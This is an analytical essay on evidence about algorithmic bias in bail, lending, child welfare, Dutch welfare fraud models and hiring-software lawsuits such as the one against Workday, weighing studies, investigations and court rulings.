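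Kim and Eisler overstate the contrast between algorithms and human decision makers in places. Employers usually have a recruiter pick from the software's shortlist, which brings back some of the discretion that made the Wal-Mart case fail. Language models also give varying answers. They reply that the variation averages out over many runs, which is true if the prompt and the order of candidates stay the same.

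A bigger difficulty is that few such lawsuits have succeeded. Kim and Eisler say this is because applicants seldom know that software screened them and see only their own result. They want courts to let testers with fictitious applications sue, as testers already can in housing. They would also require employers, lenders and landlords to report outcomes by race, and would give regulators a right to see aggregate results. Matched testers can miss disparate impact, so the reporting rules matter more for detecting it, and until similar rules exist the advantage will remain mostly potential.

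### Simulating bail in New York

Software that is easier to check than a person could still make worse decisions. The best-known evidence that it would make better ones is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three other researchers. They trained a model on data from New York City arrests between 2008 and 2013, after which judges decided whether to release about 750,000 defendants. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the model predicted missed court dates. The paper calls these "crime", but they depend much less on where police patrol than arrest records do.

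Comparing an algorithm with a judge is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge jails people who behave erratically in the courtroom. The file does not record their behaviour, so a model trained on released defendants will rate these people as reliable as calmer ones with the same record. The model may then look better than the judge only because nobody can see its mistakes about the people who were jailed.

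The researchers got around part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, to whom the court assigns cases more or less at random. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 miss court. An analyst has the model choose the 100 riskiest people among the lenient judge's 900 and counts them as jailed. If 50 of those 100 missed court, the remaining 800 include only 85 who did. The model has then released as many people as the strict judge, with 25 fewer missed appearances. The analyst knows the real outcome for all 800 because the lenient judge released them.

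This method can only add to the defendants the lenient judge jailed, so it cannot show what would happen if the model released one of them. For their citywide figures, the researchers therefore assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. On that assumption, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to return to court.

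The paper also correctly reports that the gains are possible with smaller racial disparities, but the disparities do not shrink automatically. The table compares rules that jail the same number of people.

| Who decides | Black share of those jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 57.3% | – |
| Model, with no racial constraint | 59.8% | 24.7% |
| Model, matched to the judges' racial mix | 57.3% | 24.6% |
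| Model, with equal release rates for every race | 48.8% | 23.0% |

Without an adjustment for race, the model would have made the jail population slightly more Black. Equalising release rates across races would reduce accuracy surprisingly little, but the court would need a different cut-off for each race, which raises the same legal problem as Chouldechova's proposal for COMPAS. New York could avoid that problem by using the model to jail fewer people. Black and Hispanic defendants made up almost nine-tenths of those jailed, so they would receive most of the benefit.

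### Lenders with and without loan officers

Mortgage lending allows a comparison based on real prices instead of simulated ones. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett et al., 2022) studied loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee against default. The companies charge for that guarantee according to a grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the home's value. Because the lender does not bear the risk of default, two borrowers in the same cell of the grid should cost it about the same, and credit risk does not explain any difference in their interest rates.

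Kim and Eisler summarise a study which found that Latino and Black borrowers paid about five to eight basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on home-purchase loans. On a $300,000 loan, that is $150 to $240 a year. An early draft of the study became well known for finding that lenders using algorithms discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders. But in the published version, the racial gap was about the same at both kinds of lender for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed. It was smaller at the algorithmic lenders only for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves many buyers with small deposits.

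Software can remove a loan officer's prejudice, but the lender still has an interest in charging whatever a customer will accept. If Black and Latino borrowers have fewer lenders nearby or compare fewer offers, a program that sets prices for profit may charge them more without using race. This is close to what Oscar Gandy predicted in 1993. The data do not establish that profit-driven pricing is the cause, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that automation fixes discrimination by removing people from the process.

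### What judges do with a score

Most courts leave the final decision to the judge, so the effect of a risk score depends on how judges respond to it. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in 2011. According to The Intercept (2020), Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits.

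Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of giving judges a risk forecast from the effect of recommending a decision. Kentucky judges already received each defendant's risk level before the reform. From June 2011 they also received a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone with a risk score below 14. The share of decisions without money bail then rose by 10 to 15 percentage points among those defendants, compared with the trend among people who scored 14 or more. The rise was similar for people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily recognise as low risk without software. Albright suggests that the recommendation shielded elected judges from blame, because they could point to the legislature's rule if a released defendant committed a violent crime.

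The advice raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants, the imbalance that Narayanan described. Before the reform, 31.2% of white defendants and 29.8% of Black defendants got lenient bail, a gap of 1.4 points. Afterwards the gap was 9.3 points. Albright calculates that it would have been 3.3 points if every judge had followed the recommendation.

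Defenders of software can argue from these numbers that judges' discretion made the gap almost three times as large as the rule would have, while critics can reply that the gap was smallest before the recommendations arrived. Both groups got lenient bail more often than before, and personal prejudice may not be the main cause of the widening. When Albright let the estimated effect of the reform vary by judge, the racial difference in that effect shrank by 75%, so most of it came from differences between judges.

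Kentucky changed its law for everyone at once, so researchers have to infer what would have happened without the change. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on age and criminal history. Clerks gave the judge the score only when the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge released 705 of 943 people on a signature alone when the score was withheld, and 705 of 948 when it was provided. The score also had little effect on racial differences, though it may have widened the gap between men and women in women's favour.

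*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later paper on the researchers' own trial, tested whether the score made judges more accurate. The score did not improve their decisions about cash bail, and replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made the decisions worse. The score has little in common with the algorithm in the New York simulation, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The New York researchers trained a flexible model on a huge set of local records and had it release the same share of defendants as the judges did. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts and weights them the same way everywhere, and the Dane County recommendations also reflected a choice about how cautious to be. Imai and colleagues thought those recommendations might be needlessly severe.

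Judges in Utah were more severe than the recommendations of an algorithmic score. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they did not have the score and 23.6% when they did. Even with the score, they demanded cash from or jailed about seven in ten of the people whom its recommendation would have released. The score therefore affected decisions, but judges who disagreed with it usually ignored it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the wider literature, similarly finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

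People in other settings defer to algorithms much more. At the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at about the same rate. When the advice strongly favoured one race, participants followed that advice up to 90% of the time. Some did so even though they thought the advice was poor.

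These participants were not recruiters and had nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas judges have experience, strong opinions and, in Kentucky, elections to face. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that human review will catch a biased hiring model, so anyone who relies on it needs evidence that real recruiters do catch the bias.

### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, is one of the few places where researchers have studied an algorithm, the staff who use it and the two together. When someone calls to report that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has searched county records about the household, including jail stays, earlier reports and use of public mental health services. It uses these records, but not race, to estimate the chance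 that the county will remove the child from home within two years, and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides them.

Removal is a weak label because it is the county's own decision. If caseworkers have removed Black children too readily, the model will learn to treat Black children as higher risk. Families who use public services also leave longer records than families who pay for private ones, a problem that Virginia Eubanks examined in her fieldwork in the county.

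Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of a county's screening decisions and interviewed the screeners. If the county had let the algorithm's score decide, it would have investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than reports about white children. Under the screeners' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. The screeners said they considered the caller's account, which the tool could not process, and made allowances for what they saw as the tool's faults. The county objected that the score-only figure was hypothetical, because it had never meant the tool to decide alone. That objection is fair, but the figure is a good warning to any agency that plans to save money by removing the screeners.

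Cheng and colleagues did not show whether introducing the tool widened or narrowed the racial gap. Katherine Rittenhouse and two of the tool's designers compared decisions before and after its introduction and found that racial disparities narrowed. Both results can be true, because screeners with the score may treat families more equally than screeners without it, even if the score alone would treat them less equally than either group. Neither result proves that decisions improved, since a county could also close the gap by overlooking Black children who are in danger.

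For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores, which provided a test of the screeners' judgement. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, evidently because they had other information and used it. Nobody had told them about the fault.

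The best evidence about children's safety comes from a field experiment with a similar tool in Colorado. *Better Together?* (2025), by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports the results of showing child-protection teams the score for only some reports, chosen at random. Access to the score reduced hospital visits for children's injuries by roughly 30% and also reduced racial disparities in the agency's involvement with families. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that having the score let them spend more time on other details of the report; the improvement did not come from obeying the score. The size of the effect is uncertain because serious injuries are rare and the experiment covered one county, but very few other studies of automated decisions offer randomised evidence on an outcome that matters.

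### Whether doing better than a judge is enough

Critics can accept that an algorithm does better than a biased official and still object that this does not justify the decision. If judges are bad at choosing whom to jail before trial, one remedy is better forecasting and another is to jail far fewer people. Narayanan cites the view that detaining people for what they may do fails to respect them as responsible agents, who could still choose to obey the law. He also points to the burden that detention places on neighbourhoods where many people are already in jail, a harm that cannot be seen by comparing individual defendants.

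Imai and colleagues, who support better scores, make a more technical version of the objection. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if the court does not intervene, but a judge needs to know what intervening would change. The researchers divide defendants into four types. Some would be rearrested with or without cash bail, and some would not be rearrested in either case. Bail would prevent a third type from committing a new crime and cause the fourth to commit one, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. Anyone who would be rearrested after release can have a high score, whether or not bail would prevent the crime. An algorithm could therefore predict rearrest much better than a judge and still recommend bail for many people on whom bail has no useful effect.

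Respondents to Stevenson and Mayson's survey considered a month in jail roughly as bad as being the victim of a serious assault. On that scale, jailing 100 people for a month makes sense only if it prevents about 100 serious assaults. In Dane County, 109 of the 1,891 defendants, or about 6%, were arrested for a new violent crime within a year. Arrests miss some crimes, and a good risk score could identify a group with a higher rate, but only an extraordinary group would average one serious assault per person per month.

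Survey respondents may misjudge how bad jail would be. The calculation also gives a defendant's suffering the same weight as a victim's, which some voters would reject even though these defendants have not been convicted. Anyone who accepts the calculation must also accept that most pretrial detention for dangerousness is unjustified, whether a judge or an algorithm chooses the detainees.

The comparison with humans is therefore most persuasive where somebody has to lose. An employer with one vacancy must reject all but one applicant, and it is reasonable to ask whether software or a manager would do so more fairly. A court can often release people instead of jailing them, so the second figure from New York is much more useful to defenders of algorithms than the first. Using a model to catch more absconders at the same jailing rate doesn't address the critics' objection, but using one to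 jail 41.9% fewer people would reduce the practice they object to.

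## Investigations and fieldwork on welfare systems

Error rates count every wrongful flag equally, whether it led to an afternoon of paperwork or the loss of a home. To find out what happened after a flag, reporters and fieldworkers interview the people who were flagged and read the agency's internal documents. They have done much of this work on welfare systems, and the Dutch cases are unusually well documented.

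### Three American cases

The best-known fieldwork is *Automating Inequality* (2018) by Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist. She travelled to Indiana, Los Angeles and Pittsburgh and interviewed people who ran the systems and people who depended on them.

Socialist Worker's *Let them eat data* reports that in 2006 Indiana committed more than $1 billion over ten years to a group of companies to automate applications for cash aid, food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The new system treated any mistake in an application as a "failure to cooperate". Russell Prywata notes in a book review that denials doubled to more than a million in three years. Omega Young, who was among those who lost their benefits, could no longer afford her medication or rent and lost her free transport to medical appointments. Eubanks told NPR (2018) that Young died on 1 March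 2009 and that her appeal succeeded the next day.

In Los Angeles, a formula scored the vulnerability of tens of thousands of homeless people to decide who should get priority for a housing supply that was far too small. The Pittsburgh case was Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. Eubanks calls such systems a "digital poorhouse" and argues that they profile, punish and exclude poor people while officials present them as efficient.

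Eubanks's three cases involve different problems. Indiana's system made no predictions, and much of the harm came from a rule about mistakes. Los Angeles had too few homes, which no formula could fix. Only Allegheny County used a statistical model to predict harm. *Pacific Standard* objected that Eubanks's picture rests almost entirely on these three cases. Young's case shows that Indiana could cut off someone entitled to help and correct the mistake too late, but not how often that happened. Denials doubled, which gives some idea of scale, though some of the extra denials may have been correct.

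### How the Dutch benefits scandal happened

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The benefits office, a division of the tax authority, pays in advance, usually before checking anything, and later reclaims what it thinks it overpaid. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the 2020 report on the scandal by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the office turned towards fighting fraud from 2011. The office had further reason to do so when a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

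In April 2013 the office began to use a risk model, described in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament. Staff trained the model on thousands of applications that they had checked by hand and marked as correct or incorrect, counting honest mistakes as incorrect. Every month, before the office paid out, the model gave each new or changed application for childcare or rent benefit a score from 0 to 1. More than 90% scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, without knowing the score or why the model had picked them.

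One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. Staff had included it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The input's influence shrank as the model received more examples of correct applications from foreigners, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. A second letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), disclosed that another input, the age of a person's citizen service number, was linked to nationality. The model's documentation described this input as a way to tell how long someone had been in the country.

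From 2014 to 2019, staff manually checked about 79,000 people selected by the model. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. The ministry attributed part of this to the rules, since people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but said it could not rule out bias.

Until the end of 2019, a check could ruin a parent financially. Under a strict reading of the law, staff could stop the benefit and reclaim it if a document was missing or if the parent had not paid a small part of her own share of the childcare bill. A parent who received €10,000 and left €200 of her share unpaid could owe the state the whole €10,000.

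Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the authorities demanded such sums immediately and in full, even over a missing signature. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. When parents asked what they had done wrong, officials consistently refused to explain. Narayanan thinks fairness research neglects this kind of failure. Amnesty also found that the tax authority had a perverse incentive, because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of catching them.

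### What the model did and what officials did

| Step | Who or what decided |
|---|---|
| Using nationality as an input | Staff of the benefits office |
| Choosing applications to check | The model, up to the number staff could handle |
| Judging whether an application was wrong | Staff, without seeing the score |
| Reclaiming a whole benefit over a small error | Officials, applying the law strictly |
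| Pursuing suspected organised fraud | Fraud teams, who could also receive the model's scores |

If the office had picked applications at random and kept the same law, it would still have ruined families over small errors, but fewer of those families would have been foreign. If it had kept the model and reclaimed only the €200, foreigners would still have faced more checks but would have lost much less. Removing nationality from the model, or equalising the rate of checks, would have addressed only the discrimination. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) argues that a system can be statistically fair and still be predatory if its purpose is to punish.

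The model's part in the scandal is easy to exaggerate. Amnesty International itself calls it "a small but important" aspect. O'Sullivan also writes that the system penalised dual nationality, but according to the ministry, the model gave a Dutch citizen with a second passport the same score as one without. Officials looked up second nationalities in their fraud investigations, which were largely separate from the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that most of the parents whom the authorities wrongly accused were migrants or the children of migrants. Many children of migrants are Dutch citizens, so the nationality input cannot explain why officials pursued them, though low income, single parenthood or the fraud teams' own suspicions might.

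Amnesty and the ministry also disagree about what happened to people who were selected. Amnesty says the office suspended their benefits. The ministry says that existing payments continued and only requested increases were delayed, although new applicants sometimes waited months for any money.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found three unlawful uses of nationality. The office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used nationality in the risk model and used it to look for organised fraud. The authority ruled that the last two were also discriminatory, because the distinction had no reasonable relation to its aim. It later fined the finance minister. The ministry accepts that the model should never have been used in that form, but points out that a foreign nationality alone was never enough for selection and that the model did not decide entitlement.

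Examining documents revealed facts that nobody could have calculated from the scores. In 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Two years later, the head of the benefits office conceded that its earlier statements were wrong or incomplete. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that the fraud teams had not used the model in their investigations. Four months later, after questions from journalists, it reported that those teams had received the scores.

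### Compensation in 2026

The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 42,000 parents as victims. It turned away 14,805 of them after a quick first check and recognised them only after a full assessment, according to figures given to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 others. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that each received €30,000 or more and that the ministry will not ask for the money back. That comes to at least €600 million. If NRC is right, nearly half of the recognised parents were not victims, so the official total is a poor measure of how many people the state harmed.

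NRC also reported that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims. By the end of 2027, the government wants to make an offer to every parent who is owed further compensation. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one of the main compensation routes, run by a foundation, settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675.

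The harm to children is further from being resolved. The government had promised to review the files of children whom the authorities took from affected families, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review would not go ahead for now. According to the parliamentary question *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a court ruling published on 25 November held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent.

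### Rotterdam's model, tested from the inside

The ministry told parliament that it could not hand over the childcare model, but Rotterdam handed over a similar one. From 2017 to 2021 the city used it to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for the risk that they had broken the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Some investigations involved only documents, while in others inspectors visited people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes.

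Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, asked governments across Europe for their models, and only Rotterdam gave it this level of access. The city refused to release the training data, but it sent charts whose underlying code contained the real records, without names. The reporters kept the records for their tests.

The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. To isolate one input, the reporters made two copies of the data that differed only in that input and compared how many people in each copy passed the high-risk threshold. People were 1.25 times as likely to pass the threshold with gender set to female as with gender set to male. When the reporters changed all the inputs that measured skill in Dutch, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to pass the threshold as people with good Dutch. Dutch equality law treats selection by language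 as indirect discrimination by origin. However, Turkish speakers were under-represented among the high scores.

The reporters found that a migrant mother was over five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. They had built both profiles from traits they already knew would raise or lower the score, so the comparison shows how far apart two people's scores could be. The average gap between migrants and others was probably much smaller.

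Lighthouse Reports could not calculate false positive rates, because the city withheld the results of past investigations. People with poor Dutch may have broken the rules more often, perhaps because they misunderstood a form. But the model predicted poorly for everyone. The city's evaluation found it only 50% better than picking people at random, and random checks had found some breach in about 21% of cases. If the city meant that flagged people were one and a half times as likely to have broken a rule as people picked at random, about two-thirds of those flagged had done nothing wrong. Age was the model's most important input, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

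Rotterdam accepted the general findings. It said its own tests had reached similar conclusions, it had changed the inputs four times, and no such model could be entirely free of bias. The city had paused the system in 2021, two years before the reporters published, though some accounts credit them with ending it. The Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes the pause to outside auditors, who warned that some inputs could produce biased results and that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

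Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that anyone could have found the biases beforehand by examining the model's categories and the history of Dutch welfare. The auditors' warning supports this argument. Someone who reads a list of inputs can see that language is a risky one, but could not have predicted the result for Turkish speakers or how much each input mattered.

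### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which new welfare applications need investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, used only 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age. It also gave Lighthouse Reports the code and ran the reporters' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

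The original model still treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, and how it did so depended on the measure.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because its flags on them were more often wrong. The measures conflict because staff had marked about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data as worth investigating, but only 47% of the Dutch ones. The same kind of difference in base rates divided ProPublica and Northpointe. The city admitted that the staff's marks involved subjective judgement.

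Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. But equalising that share can still leave blameless people in one group more likely to be investigated. If the city had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, a blameless Dutch applicant would have had about a 26% chance of investigation and a blameless non-Dutch applicant about 35%, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group was blameless.

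To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The gap in wrongful flags by nationality almost vanished in tests on earlier applications, though the gap between full-time parents and others grew.

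In the summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications with real problems. Lighthouse Reports suspects the threshold for flagging was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

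Chance may be part of the explanation. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A gap of 22% would mean it wrongly flagged about 26 more women than men, and a model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large about once in thirteen pilots. The city therefore had weak evidence of a new bias and no good evidence that the model was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

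Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers. According to the city's analysis, they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that the decision was "a bit like no decision", because nobody had corrected the caseworkers' bias either.

### The people under investigation

Amsterdam had consulted welfare recipients through its Participation Council, a committee of 15 recipients and advocates. The council first saw the plan in autumn 2021 and persuaded the city to drop age and several other inputs. In March 2022 it called for the experiment to end, writing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree.

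The council's objection would have stood even if the bias tests had found no bias. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, readily agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, officials' distrust and the duty to report every small change in circumstances. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. NL Times reported that in May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination.

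In the United States, some community groups do this research themselves. Our Data Bodies, a project whose members included Eubanks, interviewed residents of Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles about the data that public agencies and companies hold on them. They described how records from one part of their lives, such as an old conviction, affected their chances of getting a job or a home. Gandy had described this accumulation of disadvantage in theory. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group in Los Angeles, combined police records with surveys and discussions among residents to study predictive policing, including PredPol. Its members wanted the programmes abolished regardless of their error rates.

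Local campaign groups can ask questions that an agency would not think of, and people may tell a neighbour what they would hide from an official. But campaigners often reach people who already share their concerns, so although their interviews are good evidence of what kinds of harm occur, they are poor evidence of what share of residents suffer them.

### What a severe case can establish

Reporters choose cases like Young's because they are severe, so a reader who knows only those cases will overestimate the usual harm. But reporting also misses some harm, because someone who gives up on a claim and tells nobody will not appear in any article.

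Access to software is just as uneven. Amsterdam complied with the reporters' request immediately, and they concluded that the city was so open because it had taken such care. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. When Amnesty investigated Danish welfare algorithms, a contractor withheld details of its agreement with the authorities, citing confidentiality, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The systems that outsiders can test most thoroughly may therefore be better than the rest.

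A single case is enough to refute an agency's assurance that something cannot happen and to show where a procedure failed, but estimating how often it fails requires a sample. Researchers could randomly select a few hundred of the 79,000 people whom Dutch staff checked after the model flagged them, and record how long each waited, what officials demanded and whether the demand was justified. The benefits office also checked some applications chosen at random. Following those applicants in the same way would help separate the harm caused by the model's selections from the harm that anyone checked by the office would face.

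## What lawsuits and compulsory audits have established

Rotterdam and Amsterdam voluntarily let reporters examine their models, but a court can order a company to hand over data, and a city can require employers to publish figures. In the United States, these powers have so far revealed less about racial discrimination than one might expect. Judges have mostly ruled on who may sue over automated decisions, and New York City has done little to enforce its audit law.

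### The case against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at firms that used its tools and got none. According to Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections allegedly arrived within hours. The plaintiffs argue that his résumé could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. They also allege that Workday trained its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes.

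A run of rejections proves little by itself. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. Someone with that chance each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offer from 100 applications. If the chance each time were 3%, this would rise to about 1 in 21. Among millions of applicants, some will have a record like Mobley's even if the software treats everyone fairly, so the plaintiffs have to compare groups to show disparate impact.

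The plaintiffs also had to establish that they could sue Workday, since it was not going to employ any of them. Mobley argued that the company was liable as the employers' "agent". This theory allows an applicant to challenge one vendor instead of 100 employers, each of which knows only its own decisions. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court let the claims proceed in July 2024. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Judge Rita Lin decided only that a vendor could be liable as an agent if the allegations proved true. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, and the case continued on disparate impact.

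In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 and over can opt into. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test at this stage as a low bar. When Workday objected that the group might number hundreds of millions, Lin answered that alleged widespread discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed. She also thought common evidence could show whether the system had a disparate impact by age, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations.

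The case has since widened. In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, although two federal appeals courts had held that they cannot, according to HR Dive (2026). She dismissed a cancer survivor's disability claim because it included no facts about how the software discriminated. The plaintiffs then alleged that the tools used employment gaps and patterns of medical leave, which often accompany such illnesses, and on 22 June 2026 Lin allowed this proxy claim to proceed. She also held that California's discrimination law could protect applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. A claim about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds.

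Workday calls the lawsuit's claims false and says that its technology uses qualifications and not race, age or disability. Even if that is true, it does not answer a claim of disparate impact, because a system can disadvantage a racial group without using race, as in the example of the imaginary firm by the river.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request in November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, which contain Workday's arguments rather than findings by the court. The plaintiffs challenge three features, built by two companies, that each employer chooses whether to switch on. Their declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on at least one feature and nearly 500 that had not. Workday therefore argues that there is no evidence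 its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 or more people who have joined the age claim.

The company adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. This is weak evidence in its favour because most applications end that way, so the outcomes would look alike even if a feature made rejection somewhat more likely for Black applicants. A much better test would compare impact ratios at the same employers before and after they switched on a feature. Age is harder to study because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. The plaintiffs' expert also declined to give an opinion on causation, according to Workday.

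Lin will hear the request for class certification on 9 March 2027, together with Workday's motion to break up the age collective. Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, much as Wal-Mart pointed to its managers' discretion in 2011. The hearing will test Kim and Eisler's view that software gives plaintiffs the single, identifiable practice that the Wal-Mart case lacked. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate, and certifying a class would not decide that question.

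### Eightfold and SafeRent

Plaintiffs in California are suing another hiring vendor, Eightfold AI, under credit-reporting law, which lets people see and dispute the reports that companies sell about them. They allege that Eightfold gathered personal information from unverified sources, without applicants' knowledge or consent, and used it to rank them by "likelihood of success". The plaintiffs do not have to prove a racial gap. If they win, applicants could learn what a vendor recorded about them, information that people bringing discrimination cases usually lack.

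SafeRent, a company that scored prospective tenants for landlords, settled a housing case in 2024 for about $2.3 million. Renters in Massachusetts had alleged that its score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by relying on credit history while ignoring housing vouchers that would cover much of the rent. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but accepted limits on how it scores voucher holders. The settlement did not establish whether the score discriminated.

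### New York City's bias audits

A compulsory audit could reveal a disparity before anybody sues. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year. They must also post the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

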